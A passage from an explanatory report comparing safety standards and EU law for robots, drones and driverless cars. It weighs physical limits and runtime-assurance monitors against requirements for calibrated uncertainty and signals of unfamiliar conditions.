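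UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, likewise centres on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers have to address how the product detects that it has left its ODD and what happens then. The standard does not set a minimum standard for calibration. Developers would have to defend a model's confidence if they cited it as evidence, but their safety case can be complete without mentioning it.

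### Limits that ignore the policy's predictions

Factory robots have a simpler protection. If an arm slows down or stops whenever a person comes too close, its policy's predictions matter less. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, received a major revision in 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The revision incorporated the rules for robots that share a workspace with people, which had been in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066.

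In simplified form, the distance that such a robot has to keep from a person is

S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + b + e,

where v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, t_r is the reaction time, t_s the stopping time, b the braking distance and e an allowance for errors in their measured positions. Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards the person at 1 metre per second. The arm reacts in 0.1 seconds and then stops in 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres. With an allowance of 0.1 metres, the distance is

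1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.99 metres.

The full calculation also allows for how far the person can reach. It doesn't depend on the policy, so the developer can retrain the policy without changing the result, as long as the arm's speed and braking stay the same. The only uncertainty in the formula is the measurement error, which engineers can determine by testing the sensors. If the formula allows for an error of 0.1 metres and the true error is 0.3 metres, the robot stops 0.2 metres too late. A learned person detector would bring back the problem of unfamiliar scenes, because the formula can't help if the detector misses the person.

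Where contact is permitted, the alternative is to limit its force. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the 2025 revision includes a method for measuring the maximum force of robots in the lower-risk class. The equipment maker IDEC says a robot's class depends on its mass, force and speed.

ISO's *Robotics* (2025) applies only to industrial settings and excludes consumer products, healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public. These excluded uses are where a robot is most likely to encounter objects and people unlike those in its training data.

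### Humanoid and household robots

A walking robot can fall if it simply stops, so it needs its own rules. BSI, the British standards body, found that no existing ISO standard covered industrial robots that actively keep their balance. The rules for driverless trucks exclude these robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for personal care robots doesn't apply in factories.

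A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. It has reached committee draft stage, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, reports that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. Publication is therefore unlikely before mid-2028.

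The draft's scope resembles an ODD. According to the German standards body DIN, the draft excludes hazards from extreme climates, freezers, strong magnetic fields, underground use and loads such as molten metal. A person can recognise all of these conditions. A humanoid in an ordinary warehouse full of unfamiliar packaging would be within the scope, but complying with balance rules alone would not show whether its policy can handle the packaging.

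China has a national standard for humanoid robots, HEIS 2026. According to *Standards and Regulations*, an overview by the trade publication Robot Today, it certifies the robot's intelligence, whereas North American practice certifies the workspace. A test of intelligence could include recognising unfamiliar scenes. Certifying a workspace works best where the owner controls what is in it, which is hard in a home.

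ISO is also updating its 12-year-old requirements for personal care robots. The proposal covers hazard identification, risk assessment and different ways of using the robot, but includes no limits or test methods, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, sees this as a problem. Without a test method, two manufacturers could assess the same risk of a spilled pan differently, and buyers would have no common measure for comparing their robots.

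### A trusted controller in reserve

Aircraft engineers have turned the idea of a fallback into a formal design called runtime assurance. It lets a drone use software that nobody can certify by the usual methods, such as a neural network, as long as certified parts keep its behaviour within bounds. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269, specifies four such parts:

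- An input manager checks the incoming data.
- A safety monitor watches the network's output, the aircraft's behaviour or both.
- A recovery function can keep the aircraft safe without the network.
- A switch passes control to whichever of the two the monitor selects.

Suppose a drone with a learned autopilot must never fly below 30 metres and is descending at 5 metres per second. Detecting the problem and switching controllers takes 0.3 seconds, during which the drone descends 1.5 metres. The recovery function then slows the descent at 4 metres per second squared, so the drone descends another 5²/(2 × 4) ≈ 3.1 metres before it stops. If the altimeter can be wrong by 2 metres, the monitor has to trigger at about 37 metres.

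The monitor works regardless of why the autopilot is descending. ASTM gives the example of a similar system on US Air Force F-16s, in which the untrusted component is the pilot. The system takes control when a crash into the ground is imminent and returns it once the aircraft is clear.

Protection exists only where a monitor can detect the danger and a recovery function can also deal with it. ASTM writes this as

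D = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …),

where each R is the set of conditions that one recovery function can handle and each M is the set in which one monitor works. If the monitors cover 90% of a drone's operating conditions and the recovery functions cover 85%, both are available in at most 85% and possibly in only 75%. ASTM requires designers to work out this set and to use the system only within it, so runtime assurance has something like an ODD of its own.

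The monitor has to detect when the drone is about to leave its safe state, but an unfamiliar view is not in itself a reason to intervene. A drone could fly over a landscape unlike anything in its training data without triggering an alarm, as long as it stayed high enough. The standard comes closest to an uncertainty requirement in requiring the input manager to report the accuracy and precision of the data it passes on. This covers measurements such as altitude, but the standard does not require calibrated probabilities from the network.

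A learned novelty detector would also have trouble qualifying as the safety monitor. ASTM requires the monitor to meet a level of assurance that depends on the possible harm, and a neural network usually can't be shown to meet it. The robot monitors from the previous tests raised false alarms in a third of successful runs, which would be a further obstacle because ASTM recommends that designers set an acceptable false-alarm rate.

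### What the European aviation regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency considers the operational design domain (ODD) one of the concepts that data-driven AI requires. Its guidelines separate the operating conditions of the whole system from the ODD of the machine-learning component. For example, an aircraft's operating conditions might include "daylight", while the component's ODD specifies a range of image brightness and contrast. The component's ODD describes the network's input more directly, but two images with the same brightness can still show very different scenes.

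The guidelines call on developers to monitor whether inputs stay within the component's ODD and to alert the user when they don't. They also call for an indication of how reliable an output is, which may come from an estimate of its uncertainty. The guidelines go further than the robot and car standards above, but they are not binding and set no numerical test of calibration.

Translating flight conditions into limits for a neural network remains difficult. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on this step. EASA's *CoDANN II*, an earlier research report with the company Daedalean, examined out-of-distribution detection and ways to validate uncertainty estimates for a system that spots other aircraft in camera images.

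EASA published a formal proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The public had three months to comment, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The proposal doesn't yet create duties for manufacturers.

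### EU law on robots from 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027 and covers most robots sold in the EU. If a machine has some autonomy and its behaviour can evolve, its control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space. This rule limits the machine's actions, as ISO 10218 does, but does not require the machine to report uncertainty. It is unclear whether a learned control policy counts as evolving if its weights do not change after sale.

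The AI Act also requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and their instructions must state their accuracy and how the developer measured it. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their surroundings, and a backup plan is one accepted way to achieve this. A manufacturer could satisfy the rule on stating accuracy by declaring that a robot completes 95% of its tasks, without indicating which 5% will fail.

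Lawmakers moved the dates for these duties in July 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 20 November, gives the same dates and notes that they don't depend on technical standards being ready.

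The same regulation also moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where few of the Act's articles apply directly, which matters more for robots than the delay. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the reason was possible overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must now add the high-risk requirements to the Machinery Regulation, with effect by 2 August 2028. From January 2027 until those additions apply, possibly a year and a half later, the Machinery Regulation will cover new robots without them.

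It is not yet settled how strict the additions will be. EUROGIP (2026), a French body concerned with workplace risks, notes that their effect depends on the Commission's exact wording and that harmonised machinery standards for AI are not yet available. The instructions to the Commission do not specifically mention calibration or a signal that a system is extrapolating.

A manufacturer may also argue that its policy falls outside these duties. AI that serves only automation or convenience does not count as a safety component unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. A policy for a parcel-sorting robot may therefore be exempt if a separate certified controller limits speed and force. The argument is much weaker for a robot that carries boiling water. Lawyers may dispute whether a confident mistake in an unfamiliar scene is a "malfunction", since the network is working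 as trained.

The table compares the documents on the two questions.

| Document | Calibrated uncertainty from the model? | Signal of unfamiliar conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | No | No general duty, but a developer may add one to reduce a hazard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No fixed level, each project sets its own requirements | Depends on the project |
| UL 4600 | No, but it can serve as evidence | Only for leaving the ODD |
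| ISO 10218 | No, only an allowance for errors in measured positions | No |
| ASTM F3269 | No, only the quality of input data | No, the monitor looks for unsafe behaviour |
| EASA's guidelines (not binding) | An indication of reliability, with no calibration test | Yes, for inputs outside the component's ODD |
| Machinery Regulation | No | No |
| AI Act | No, only declared accuracy | No |

### Should the rules require uncertainty estimates?

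Supporters of physical limits can point out that these limits work even when the model is confident and wrong. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) makes this case for aircraft. The learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the parts around it keep that behavior from affecting safety. Physical limits are also easier to check, because an inspector can measure a robot arm's force in an afternoon, but no one can list every scene in which its policy might be overconfident.

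The uncertainty scores researchers have tested so far also give regulators little basis for safety standards. Few are probabilities, and alarms based on them either miss many failures or interrupt many successful runs.

But physical limits only prevent harm that comes from force, speed or position. A robot that moves slowly and gently can still hand someone the wrong medicine. Many useful machines also can't run at harmless speeds. A 10 kg arm moving at 0.25 metres per second has a kinetic energy of about 0.3 joules, while a 2,000 kg car at 50 km/h has about 193,000 joules. A limit on contact force can't make a collision with that car safe, so its safety depends on predicting where people will go. Low speed doesn't guarantee safety either, since Cruise's robotaxi was moving slowly when it dragged a pedestrian.

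Some regulators may prefer to judge a car by its crash record, which they can do without access to the model. This takes a great deal of driving when the harm is rare. By the 3/n bound, a fleet must drive 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, a rate below one death per 100 million miles, which is roughly the rate for American drivers. A major software update weakens the evidence, and the record contains few miles in any rare condition. Crash records are still needed because they include failures that no monitor was built to detect.

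Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes another objection, from the pilots' association ECA, which considers "black box" systems unsuitable for aviation if people can't understand or track how they reach decisions. A calibrated probability would not meet this objection, since people may still be unable to tell how a calibrated model produced its output.

A manufacturer could easily meet a legal requirement for calibrated predictions without making anyone safer, by having the robot output its average success rate before every run. A useful requirement would have to specify the harmful event, the probability at which the robot must act differently, and the test conditions. Such a requirement makes little sense for a light arm behind a laser scanner, because the arm's physical limits already make most prediction errors harmless. It makes much more sense for driverless cars and for household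 robots that handle hot, sharp or fragile things.

A regulator could, for instance, require a robot that carries boiling water to put the pot down whenever the predicted chance of a spill exceeds 1 in 1,000. The manufacturer would then have to show that spills occur in no more than 1 in 1,000 of the runs the robot continues. This would take about 3,000 such runs without a spill, and they would have to include children, pets and wet floors for the result to mean much in a family kitchen.
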